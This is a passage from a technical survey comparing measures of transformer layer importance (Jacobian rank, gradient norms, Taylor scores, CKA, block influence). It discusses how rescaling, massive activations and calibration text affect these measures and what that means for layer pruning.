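Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose leaving out directions that have no effect on the model's output. Let $J_l(x)$ be the Jacobian of the output scores with respect to the hidden state at layer $l$, for input $x$. Their causal dimensionality is

$$\kappa_l = \mathrm{erank}\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[J_l(x)^{\top}J_l(x)\right]\right)$$

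where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. A direction in which the tokens vary a great deal adds nothing to $\kappa_l$ if changing it leaves the output the same.

Computing this exactly would take thousands of backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimate it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Sarkar and Deka count the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a threshold, repeat this with larger dictionaries, and fit a curve to find where the count would level off.

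When the dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was enlarged from about 16,000 to 1 million features, the number of features in use grew 15.6-fold, but the number above the threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The fitted curve levels off at about 1,990, or 86% of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130. The upper end is more than twice the largest possible value of $\kappa_l$, which the fit can exceed because features can outnumber dimensions. The participation ratio, a related measure of how concentrated the effects are, was only about 280.

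The method does not yet rank layers either, because Sarkar and Deka set the threshold separately at each depth to select the top 2% of features. This gave the same count, 328, at all eight depths they examined. The threshold fell 20-fold from layer 1 to layer 23, so individual features in late layers had much smaller estimated effects. This difference in sensitivity does not show how many directions each layer uses.

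#### High rank in layers that do little

For Jacobians, a high effective rank can even be a sign that a layer does very little. In a pre-norm model, a layer's Jacobian is $I + J$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection and $J$ is the Jacobian of the update. If the layer adds nothing, its Jacobian is $I$, which has the highest possible effective rank because all its singular values are 1.

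Everett shows how effective rank changes over many layers. The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and the sublayers tend to reduce its effective rank. Residual connections counteract this by carrying the signal around the sublayers. The strength of the reduction depends on the size of $J$ relative to $I$. In untrained pre-norm networks, this ratio shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's depth, for the same reason that block influence falls. Later layers therefore remove less rank, and the total loss levels off. Under post-norm, the hidden states do not grow, so the ratio stays constant and the rank collapses.

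Everett trained networks of different depths to classify small images. Those whose Jacobian rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width before training performed close to chance, while pre-norm networks, which keep their rank, trained successfully at every depth tested. A low rank for the whole network's Jacobian is therefore a useful warning of training problems. As a score for one layer, however, the rank would favour near-identity layers, which preserve rank because they change so little. Everett's main experiments concern feed-forward networks at the start of training, but the formula also gives a layer that does nothing a perfect score in trained models.

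## Gradient norms: how sensitive the loss is to a layer

The gradient norm of a layer measures how much the loss can change when the layer's weights or activations change slightly. Unlike the other three measures, it takes the model's predictions into account, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. It also depends on the scale of the layer's weights and the layer's position in the stack.

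### Computing the norm

A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The weight-gradient norm of layer $l$ combines the derivatives for all of its weight matrices $W$:

$$G_l = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in l} \|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}\|_F^2}$$

To compute the gradient norm $G_l$ of layer $l$, we square the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight in the layer, add up the squares and take the square root. If we moved the layer's weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, the loss would rise by about $\epsilon\, G_l$.

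The activation gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden state, $\delta_{l,t} = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial h_{l,t}$. Each token has its own gradient vector, and the norm is that vector's length. Changing layer $l$'s update changes the layer's output by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to the update equals the gradient with respect to the output, $\delta_{l+1,t}$. The norm of this gradient depends on how later layers use the output, so a layer that adds nothing to the hidden state can still have a large activation gradient.

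The two kinds of gradient are closely linked. If a weight matrix turns an input $x_t$ into $y_t = W x_t$, then

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_t}\, x_t^{\top}$$

For a single token, the norm of this matrix is the length of the activation gradient times the length of the input. With several tokens, each token contributes a term, and these terms can reinforce or cancel one another.

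### Choices that change the number

Studies differ in which weights they include in the gradient norm. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) uses only the value and output matrices of attention heads and the matrices of feed-forward sublayers. It leaves out the query and key matrices, which control where a head attends. *GradMAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes every weight in the layer. It also matters whether the total includes the final output matrix, whose gradient can be much larger than a layer's. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this matrix's squared gradient norm was up to 27.8 times that of the average layer in OLMo-32B. If we express each layer's gradient as a share of the total, including this matrix leaves most layers with only a few percent.

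A matrix with more weights tends to have a larger gradient norm. In the models that Ye studied, one attention matrix has 4,096 weights and one feed-forward matrix has 65,536. If the typical derivative were the same in both, the feed-forward norm would be four times as large. Ye therefore divides each norm by the square root of the number of weights, which gives the root-mean-square derivative. This division matters when comparing different kinds of sublayer, but it can't change the order of whole layers with the same number of weights.

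The order of averaging and taking norms can matter even more. Suppose one text gives a weight a derivative of 3 and another gives it −3. The average of the norms is 3, but the norm of the average is 0. At the end of training, gradients from different texts largely cancel, so the norm of the average may be small even in a layer where individual texts give large gradients. Ye averages the gradient norms of 50 batches, where each batch's gradient is itself an average over sequences. Liu and colleagues average the squared gradient norms of individual texts, and squaring gives more weight to a few texts with extreme gradients.

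*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) gives an example of such cancellation in gradients at the last hidden state of BERT-base. For individual inputs, gradients from the Barlow Twins training objective were about 60 times as long as those from next-sentence prediction. But the Barlow Twins gradients cancelled almost completely across inputs, while those from next-sentence prediction mostly pointed the same way.

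Gradient norms also depend on the loss and the text. Summing the loss over tokens gives longer texts larger gradients, and averaging it avoids this. Some studies use the nuclear norm, the sum of a gradient matrix's singular values, which is larger than the Frobenius norm when the gradient spreads over many directions.

### The Taylor score

A gradient norm leaves out how much of a change removal would make. The first-order Taylor score includes this by multiplying the gradient by what is to be removed. Let $u_{l,t}$ be the update that layer $l$ adds to token $t$. Removing the layer subtracts these updates from the stream, so the loss changes by approximately

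$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_t \delta_{l+1,t}\cdot u_{l,t}$$

Suppose one layer has an activation gradient of length 0.2 and an update of length 0.5, with a cosine of −0.1 between them. The estimated increase in loss from removing it is 0.01. If another layer has a gradient of length 0.1, an update of length 4 and a cosine of −0.5, the estimate is 0.2. The second layer has half the gradient norm, but removing it should raise the loss twenty times as much.

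The same idea works for weights. Multiplying each weight by its derivative, adding the products and reversing the sign estimates how much the loss would change if the weights were set to zero. For the output matrix of a sublayer without biases, this estimate equals the one from applying the activation formula to the sublayer's output.

*Shortened LLaMA* (2024) takes the absolute value of each product before adding them up:

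$$I_l = \sum_{W\in l}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\,W_{ij}\right|$$

This prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but they do cancel when we remove a whole layer, so the sum no longer estimates the change in loss. The early layers also scored low, although removing them severely damaged the model. *Shortened LLaMA* therefore always keeps the first four layers and the last two.

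With such protection, Taylor scores can work well. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) compared this version with three other ways to choose layers, including block influence and the perplexity after removing each layer. The Taylor version gave the best results on instruction-tuned models when the methods removed 20% or 40% of the model. On models trained to reason at length, the results were poor enough for the paper to question whether removing a fixed set of layers is suitable at all. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) includes a Taylor score among its six criteria for choosing layers.

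The Taylor score accounts for the size and direction of the removal, but it assumes the loss changes linearly and so misses any curvature.

### One model, many gradient norms

Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still have different gradient norms. In an attention head, only a weighted average over tokens comes between the value matrix and the output matrix, so multiplying the value matrix by $k$ and dividing the output matrix by $k$ leaves the head's output unchanged. But this divides the gradient with respect to the value matrix by $k$ and multiplies the gradient with respect to the output matrix by $k$.

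For example, let the output be $ab$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$, and suppose the loss rises by one unit for each unit of output. The derivatives of the loss are 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the gradient norm is 3.6. Multiplying $a$ by $k=10$ and dividing $b$ by $k$ changes the weights to 20 and 0.3 but leaves the output at 6. The derivatives become 0.3 and 20, so the norm rises to 20.0. Each weight times its derivative is 6, both before and after the change.

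The Taylor score is therefore unaffected by this kind of rescaling, with or without absolute values. If we mix the coordinates between the two matrices and undo the mixing in the second matrix, the signed score also stays the same, but the score with absolute values generally changes. In the example, the two products add up to 12, although removing the output changes the loss by only 6. The score counts the same output once for each matrix, so it is better to use one matrix from each pair.

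Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices that allow such a trade in scale:

| Pair of matrices | Output unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Query and key | Yes |
| Value and output | Yes |
| Feed-forward input and output, ReLU activation | Yes |
| Feed-forward input and output, GELU activation | No |
| Feed-forward up and down, SwiGLU activation | Yes, if the gate matrix stays fixed |

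SwiGLU is common in current language models. Some models share key and value matrices among several heads, and those heads must then use the same factor.

For one pair, let $A$ be the gradient norm of the first matrix and $B$ that of the second. After rescaling, the squared norm of the pair is $A^2/k^2 + B^2k^2$. This has a minimum of $2AB$ but no maximum, so we can make the score as large as we like by choosing $k$. In a second paper, *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that rescaling attention heads separately can produce any ranking of them without changing any predictions. The same reasoning applies to whole layers, since each layer contains such pairs.

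In Kim's 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the median overlap between the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling was only one in three. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of an ELECTRA sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but their gradients led to different choices for 4 of the 22 heads to remove. After pruning, one version scored 50.92%, close to guessing on this two-way task, and the other scored 94.84%.

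These rescalings were deliberate, and ordinary training seems to leave the pairs closer to balance. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to give the two matrices of each pair equal norms. But some compression methods rescale weights on purpose, so ranking layers by gradient norm after using one is risky. Balancing each pair before measuring gives a unique answer, and in Kim's tests it restored identical pruning decisions.

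These offsetting changes in scale leave every hidden state unchanged, so they don't affect block influence, CKA or the effective rank of the hidden states. They also leave the activation gradients in the residual stream unchanged.

### The effect of depth

In a pre-norm model with random initial weights, early layers have larger gradients simply because they come early. This is again because the hidden states grow. Passing a gradient back through block $j$ multiplies it by $(I+J_j)^{\top}$, where $J_j$ is the Jacobian of the block's update. This gives the original gradient plus a term that has passed through the sublayers.

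This second part shrinks with depth, because normalisation divides the gradient by about $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the hidden state. Since $\sigma^2$ grows roughly in proportion to $j$ at initialisation, the squared length of the second part is about $c/j$ times that of the incoming gradient, where $c$ depends on the initial weights. With random weights, the two parts are nearly perpendicular on average, and their squared lengths add up:

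$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_j\|^2 \approx \left(1+\frac{c}{j}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{j+1}\|^2$$

These factors multiply to about $(L/l)^c$ between block $l$ and the last block $L$. With 32 blocks and $c=1$, the activation gradient is 1.4 times as long after block 16 as after the last block, and 4.1 times as long after block 1. Most of the change occurs in the first few blocks.

The weight gradients follow the same trend. Pre-norm normalises the inputs to each sublayer, so they have about the same length at every depth, and differences in weight gradients come mainly from differences in activation gradients.

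More detailed calculations support this account. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also finds that the gradient passing back through a sublayer is divided by the scale of the residual stream. It then describes a design that keeps the variance of the hidden states at 1, and shows that the variance of the gradient in this design stays roughly constant with depth. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) compares a theory of gradient growth with measurements in an untrained vision transformer of 128 blocks. In the middle and deep layers, the predicted and measured values typically differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

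#### Measured profiles under pre-norm and post-norm

In *Mix-LN*, Li, Yin and Liu (2024) trained two LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised, and recorded the gradient norm of each layer at the start of training. Under pre-norm, the gradient norms decreased with depth. Under post-norm, they were larger in the late layers and nearly vanished in the early ones.

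They attribute the post-norm profile to the normalisation on the main path, which divides the gradient by $\sigma$ at every step of the backward pass. When $\sigma$ is above 1, these repeated divisions shrink the gradient over many layers. The factor $I+J$ can partly offset this by lengthening the gradient, so the amount of shrinkage depends on both $\sigma$ and $I+J$.

In the trained post-norm model, removing any one of the first eight layers did little harm, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the trained pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed with negligible effect. The gradient profile at the start of training therefore matched the broad pattern of layer importance at the end. But this compares only two models, and both quantities change with depth, so it doesn't show that gradients can identify the more important of two neighbouring layers.

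Li and colleagues concluded that pre-norm causes late layers to contribute little. They then used post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. This lowered perplexity at every model size they compared, for example from 18.65 to 18.18 at 1 billion parameters. The improvement shows that the position of the normalisation matters, but it could come from larger gradients in the late layers, from other changes the design makes to the hidden states, or both.

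#### A lemma that predicts the opposite

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026) state a lemma in *LAARA* that gradients never grow as they pass back to earlier layers. The lemma assumes that the slope of the activation function is at most $\beta$, that no weight matrix can stretch a vector by more than a factor of $\gamma$, and that $\beta\gamma\le 1$. Late layers would then have the largest gradients, wherever the normalisation is placed.

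The proof mentions residual connections but leaves them out of the Jacobian. It uses

$$J_l = \mathrm{diag}(\phi')\,W_l$$

where $\phi'$ holds the slopes of the activation function. With a residual connection, the Jacobian is $I+\mathrm{diag}(\phi')W_l$, which can stretch a gradient by up to $1+\beta\gamma$. Take a model with one coordinate, a slope of 1 and a weight of 0.5, which satisfies the assumptions. Without residual connections, each layer halves the gradient, and 12 layers reduce it to 0.0002 of its original size. With them, each layer multiplies it by 1.5, and 12 layers enlarge it 130-fold. The lemma therefore holds for plain stacks of layers but not for transformers.

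Tripathi and colleagues measured gradients that rise with depth when they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, but this model is post-norm, like BERT. The result agrees with the post-norm profile in *Mix-LN*, so explaining it doesn't require a general law. They also measured the gradients of adapters, each a product of two small matrices, $BA$. The gradient of $A$ is proportional to the size of $B$, which starts at zero, so part of the profile may reflect how much each adapter has learned. Their method for sizing adapters uses gradients measured during training and doesn't depend on the lemma.

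### Redundant components

Ye tested whether the components with large gradients are the ones a model needs. The test used small transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 128, trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 20 components to rank, made up of 16 heads and 4 feed-forward sublayers.

Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven, choosing a length at which the model was right some of the time but not nearly always. On these lists, Ye measured each layer's gradients and how much removing the layer reduced the share of lists that the model got entirely right. Ye repeated the experiment with different random starting weights and computed the Spearman correlation between the gradient and removal rankings in each run.

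| Task | Runs | Correlation, mean ablation | Correlation, zero ablation | Range over runs, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

The gradient norm was a fairly good guide on reversal and a poor one on sorting. The type of ablation made little difference.

On sorting, heads in layer 1 (counting from 0) often ranked much higher by gradient norm than by how much removing them hurt performance, and heads in layer 3 often ranked much lower. The heads' gradient norms averaged 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 in layers 0 to 3, so depth alone could explain part of the mismatch. Comparing heads only within the same layer would help separate the effect of depth from other causes.

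#### Removing components together

Ye then removed the components whose importance the gradient seemed to overestimate on sorting. Removing just one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the loss from removing a single component. The ten runs had 35 overrated heads, or 3.5 per run, so adding up the individual losses would predict a joint loss of about 11 points. The actual loss is about four times as large, which is still strong evidence that these components compensate for each other.

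A first-order measure can't detect redundancy between heads, because its estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. Suppose two heads each supply a signal of 1, and the loss depends on the total signal $s$ as $\ln(1+e^{-4(s-0.5)})$. The loss is 0.002 with both heads, 0.13 with one and 2.13 with neither. The Taylor score predicts an increase of only 0.01 for removing one head and 0.02 for removing both, because it uses the gradient at $s=2$, where the loss is nearly flat.

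Redundancy produces small gradients in this example, but it doesn't always. If several heads write to a direction that the loss is sensitive to, they can all have large gradients even though the model could do without any one of them. This explanation fits Ye's results, though Ye presents it as a hypothesis.

Removing components one at a time also misses redundancy, because each backup head appears nearly useless on its own even though together they are essential. On sorting, removing the two most overrated components lowered the score by 25.4 points, while removing the two most underrated ones lowered it by only 13.9. (On reversal, the opposite held, with drops of 10.1 and 36.4 points.) The gradient's high ranking of the backup heads was therefore partly right for removing several components at once. *One-for-All Pruning* (2025) describes a related problem with layers, citing evidence that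 keeping the set with the highest total score does not necessarily give the best pruned model.

#### Limits of the small models

Ye's models are tiny, and each learned a single artificial task. The test also compares heads and sublayers within a model rather than ranking whole layers. Ye expects the mismatch to be worse in large language models because they have more redundancy, but leaves testing pretrained models to future work.

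The removal ranking may be noisy. The joint losses are all whole percentages, which suggests that each run used about 100 test lists. With 20 components and many individual losses of only a few points, much of the order could be due to chance, and noise in one ranking lowers its correlation with any other. The low average correlation on sorting is therefore weaker evidence against gradients than the large gap between individual and joint removal.

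### What gradients show about training

Gradients most directly describe how training would change a model. In plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, one update to layer $l$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\,G_l^2$. Updating a layer with a large gradient norm would therefore quickly reduce the loss on the text used to compute the gradient.

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Multiplying all of a layer's gradients by 10 leaves its steps almost unchanged, so the gradient norm doesn't determine how far the layer's weights move. Kim found that the scale of the weights still affects training. Rescaling the matrix pairs of a 124-million-parameter model barely changed its loss at first, but after further training its perplexity was 3.78 higher than the original's.

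The training text can substantially change how gradient norms vary across layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, measured gradients in ten language models for answers with and without written reasoning. When the training text gave only the answer, gradients were larger, especially in the early layers, and differed more between layers. For the value matrices of Qwen2-1.5B on a set of algebra questions, the gradient's nuclear norm differed between neighbouring layers by an average of 17.32 with answers alone, 2.36 with brief reasoning and 0.64 with detailed reasoning.

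Longer text alone doesn't seem to explain this, since lengthening the answers in a test of Wikipedia knowledge did not have the same effect. The models are old, but the result is a reason to measure gradients on the kind of text the model will be used on. Changing the weights may matter less than changing the text, since Ran and colleagues found that the gradient profiles of Pythia and OLMo models were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning on a task.

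#### Which layers change during fine-tuning

Billa measured how much each depth of a model changed during fine-tuning, in 240 runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The main measure was Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match another as closely as possible. Billa then fitted a line through the changes at seven depths. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, meaning that activations changed more at depths closer to the output.

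To test whether larger steps in late layers caused this pattern, Billa repeated some runs, scaling the change in each layer's weights after every training step to 0.1% of the norm of those weights. The table shows the slopes for four decoder models with two objectives, next-token prediction and SimCSE, which trains the model to recognise two versions of the same text as similar.

| Model | Next-token prediction, standard | Next-token prediction, equalised | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equalised |
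|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

With next-token prediction, the slope persisted in three of the four models and disappeared in Pythia-160M. However, a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had a slope of 0.265 with equalised steps. With SimCSE, the slope disappeared or reversed in all four models. Billa's explanation is that SimCSE gives the early layers almost no gradient, so equalising their steps mostly amplifies noise.

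Unequal steps therefore explain only part of the pattern. The rest doesn't necessarily mean that late layers have a special role in learning. A late hidden state includes the changed outputs of every earlier layer, so activations could change more with depth even if every layer contributed equally. Gradients alone also don't show where new weights would be most useful, and an attempt to place adapters by gradient norm has failed.

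### Pruning layers by gradient norm

The best results for the gradient norm as a measure of importance come from *GradMAP*. It scores each layer by the squared gradient norm of all the layer's weights, averaged over 128 short passages from Wikipedia. The method removes the layer with the lowest score, recomputes the scores for the smaller model and repeats.

Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with several others, removing a quarter of each model. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests and perplexity on WikiText-2, before any repair of the pruned models. SLEB measures the actual loss after removing each remaining layer in turn, then removes the layer whose removal gives the lowest loss.

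| Measure used to choose layers | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy / perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy / perplexity | Vicuna-7B, accuracy / perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 66.79 / 12.18 | 69.31 / 10.98 | 66.85 / 16.23 |
| Squared gradient norm | 56.08 / 21.50 | 59.33 / 19.39 | 55.88 / 28.49 |
| Loss after removal (SLEB) | 55.96 / 21.76 | 57.79 / 18.83 | 54.88 / 31.66 |
| Block influence | 54.19 / 33.31 | 58.97 / 23.85 | 52.98 / 48.37 |
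| Relative magnitude | 53.85 / 59.06 | 52.44 / 55.24 | 55.09 / 63.62 |

The gradient norm gave the highest accuracy in all three models and the lowest perplexity in two. It also matched or beat SLEB on most results and was much faster, taking about two minutes to prune LLaMA2-7B compared with SLEB's thirteen. On three further models, its average accuracy was 0.9 to 8.4 points higher than that of block influence.

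Much of this success depends on recomputing the scores. When Liu and colleagues ranked the layers only once and removed the lowest quarter together, accuracy fell from 56.08 to 50.07 in LLaMA2-7B and from 55.88 to 50.92 in Vicuna-7B. Both results are below those for block influence and relative magnitude in the table. Gradient norms computed on the intact model were therefore a poor guide to which group of layers to remove, as we would expect if layers are redundant. Recomputing helps because the gradients of the remaining layers can change after the removal of a layer that could compensate for them.

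Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to use the score. Starting from the Taylor estimate, they derive an upper bound on the average squared change in loss from removing layer $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta\mathcal{L})^2\right] \le \frac{M_i^2}{\sigma_{\min}^2(J_i)}\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is their score, $M_i$ is the length of the layer's longest update, and $\sigma_{\min}(J_i)$ is the smallest singular value of the derivative of the update with respect to the layer's weights. They argue that only $s_i$ varies across layers, so ranking by $s_i$ ranks layers by the worst damage their removal could do. But $M_i$ and $\sigma_{\min}(J_i)$ also vary across layers, and they index both by layer. A layer with a small gradient and a very long update can therefore have a higher bound than one with a large gradient and a short update. The support for the score comes from the pruning results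 instead.

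## Why the four measures give different rankings

Block influence, CKA, effective rank and the gradient norm respond to different changes in the hidden states, so they can disagree about a layer even when all four scores are correct. They can also disagree because a few extreme values can dominate one measure and barely affect another. The scores also depend on the calibration text and on whether we average over the tokens of each text first.

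### Three layers acting on four tokens

In a small example, four tokens have two-dimensional hidden states: (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Their singular values are 4.24 and 1.41, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. The table shows the scores of three layers that each receive these states.

| Layer | What it does | BI | CKA of input and output | Effective rank of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
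| A | Rotates every state by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| B | Triples the second coordinate | 0 | 0.78 | 2 |
| C | Adds (10, 0) to every state | 0.95 | 1 | 1.75 if centred, 1.27 if not |

Layer A turns every state to a perpendicular direction but keeps the distances and angles between the tokens the same. Layer B lengthens two of the states and turns none, because each token lies on one of the axes. The tokens now form a square instead of a flattened diamond, so CKA falls below 1 and the effective rank reaches its maximum of 2. Layer C moves every token the same distance in the same direction. The cosines between its inputs and outputs are 1, 0.10, −1 and 0.10, which average 0.05.

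BI therefore ranks the layers A, C, B. One minus CKA puts B first and ties the other two at zero. The size of the change in effective rank also puts B first if we centre the states, but C first if we don't.

None of these numbers depends on how the model uses the states afterwards. If the loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors, removing layer A doesn't change the loss, even though A has the highest BI. The derivative of the loss with respect to A's rotation angle is also zero. If the loss depends only on the first coordinate, removing layer B doesn't change the loss, even though B has the lowest CKA, and the derivative with respect to B's scale factor is zero.

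In both cases the gradient correctly identifies the useless layer. But a layer the model needs can also have a zero gradient. Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the tokens' first coordinates and the targets 0, −1, 0 and 1. Layer A produces exactly these values, so the loss is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient with respect to the angle is also zero. Without layer A, the first coordinates are 3, 0, −3 and 0, and the loss rises to 5. The first-order Taylor score also fails, because it multiplies the size of the removal by this zero gradient.

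### Massive activations and the first token

In the example, the longest state is only three times as long as the shortest, but real models contain far more extreme values. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found values in the layer outputs that were more than 1,000 times the average absolute value. These values appeared in a few fixed coordinates, on the start token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

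In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations arise in the feed-forward sublayer of the second layer, where a few unusually large weights amplify one another's effects. The residual stream then carries the values through the middle of the model. In the last layers, updates of the opposite sign gradually cancel them.

The first token also tends to receive an unusual amount of attention. The weights of an attention head must add up to one, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that many heads, especially in deeper layers, put most of their weight on the special start token, which always comes first and has no meaning of its own. An and colleagues found that more than 95% of the tokens with massive activations also attracted extreme amounts of attention. The vectors that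 heads read from these tokens are comparatively short, so attending to them adds little to the other tokens' states.

A token can't attend to later ones, so a special start token has the same state in every text, and that state can't show how a layer processes the words that follow.

#### Effects on the scores

Extreme values affect the measures differently, as a small example shows. Suppose a text has 64 ordinary tokens, one for each combination of six yes-or-no features, written as 1 or −1. The states entering a layer hold the first three features in three coordinates, and the layer replaces them with the other three. A fourth coordinate is zero both before and after the layer.

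We can then add an outlier in two ways. We can add a start token whose state is (0, 0, 0, 100) before and after the layer, or we can set the fourth coordinate of every ordinary token to 10. A coordinate with unusually large values, like this one, is called an outlier channel.

| Hidden states | BI | CKA of input and output | Effective rank of the input, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens only | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
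| With the extreme start token | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| With the constant outlier channel | 0.03 | 0 | 3.00 |

The start token raises CKA from 0 to almost exactly 1, even though the layer has replaced everything that distinguished the ordinary tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem of dominant data points in image networks. BI barely changes because it averages over all tokens equally, regardless of the length of their vectors.

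The constant channel, by contrast, reduces BI almost to zero because it makes each token's input and output point in nearly the same direction. It doesn't change CKA or the centred effective rank, because subtracting the mean removes the constant. Without centring, the effective rank would fall to 2.21.

Massive activations affect BI most in the layers that create or cancel them, where the start token can turn by nearly 90 degrees. If the other tokens have an average BI of 0.02, this turn raises the layer's score to 0.024 in a 256-token text and to 0.081 in a 16-token text. In the layers between, the start token hardly turns, so including it lowers the average only slightly.

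Massive activations can also create patterns across the whole stack as they appear and disappear. While the same extreme tokens persist, they raise the CKA similarity between layers and lower the effective rank. In LLaMA2-7B, this alone could produce a bright square in the CKA heatmap that excludes the first layers and the last one. Ding and colleagues found roughly that pattern in the same model.

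The effect on gradient norms is harder to predict. Normalisation tends to make the activation gradient small for extreme tokens because their hidden states have large norms. But An and colleagues found extreme values in the inputs to the feed-forward sublayer's second matrix, in a few early and late layers. The gradient for that matrix's weights is the activation gradient multiplied by these inputs, so the small gradients reduce it while the extreme inputs increase it.

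#### Measurements in real models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal directions needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in the hidden states at each depth. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the count fell gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, it dropped to very few in the middle layers, even for 95% of the variance, and rose again only near the end.

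The collapse coincided with extreme activations. The largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Massive activations are a likelier explanation for the sharpest dips than next-token prediction, to which Skean and colleagues had attributed the dip in Pythia's entropy. Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 also learn by predicting the next token, but they show no such collapse.

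The states kept other information despite the collapse. Li and Subramani trained simple classifiers to recover a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, from its hidden state. The classifiers' accuracy stayed high even in the layers with few dominant directions.

Part of the difference between models may come from which tokens were measured. Li and Subramani recorded hidden states only at the positions of words. The standard tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no special start token, so the first word of a sentence can occupy the first position. The Llama and Gemma tokenizers do add one, which the recordings leave out because it isn't a word. The low maximum for Llama therefore doesn't rule out much larger values on its start token.

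In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) recomputed similarity scores without outlier channels. They were training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B, and wanted to know which layers of the two models correspond. Before this training, CKA between the two models' middle layers reached 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a mathematics test and the large one scored 82.9%.

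Yang and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each coordinate over all layers and tokens of 64 texts, and treated the top 1% of coordinates as outlier channels. In the five models they examined, the largest channel was 32 to 83 times the median one. After a projection that matched the widths of the two models, the average cosine between paired layers was 0.88. Leaving out the outlier channels reduced this average to 0.29 and moved the best matches in the CKA map closer to pairs of layers at the same relative depth.

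These figures compare two separate models. Two layers of one model share a residual stream, so their similarity may fall less when we leave out the same channels. The experiment also doesn't show that outlier channels are useless. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the signal that trained the small model to match the large one's hidden states, its final test score fell from 11.33 to 5.60. When the small model also trained on the large model's predictions, leaving them out lowered the score from 55.57 to 45.25. A score without outlier channels describes how the layer treats the remaining channels, and it is best reported next to the full score.

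Usama and Jung switch from cosine to CKA when the cosine map is too uniform to give useful groups. They reject a map if one group contains more than 40% of the layers, or if an entropy measure shows that the group sizes are very unequal. They rejected the cosine maps of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, where the largest group contained 46% to 58% of the layers. In the other nine models, the largest group contained at most 22%.

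The test predicted which measure would work better for pruning. In the four rejected models, groups based on cosine gave an average perplexity 25.3 higher than groups based on CKA, but in the other nine it was 9.3 lower. Large values shared by all texts may have caused the uniform maps by pushing every cosine towards 1, as in the example with the constant channel, but Usama and Jung did not test this explanation. Their test can also miss some distortions, because outliers may inflate all the cosines and still leave enough variation to form balanced groups.

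### The calibration text

A measure can rank a model's layers differently on different texts. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) computed BI on books and on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and AIME24. They used two models trained for long written reasoning, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the first five layers that *ShortGPT* would remove, with layers numbered from 0.

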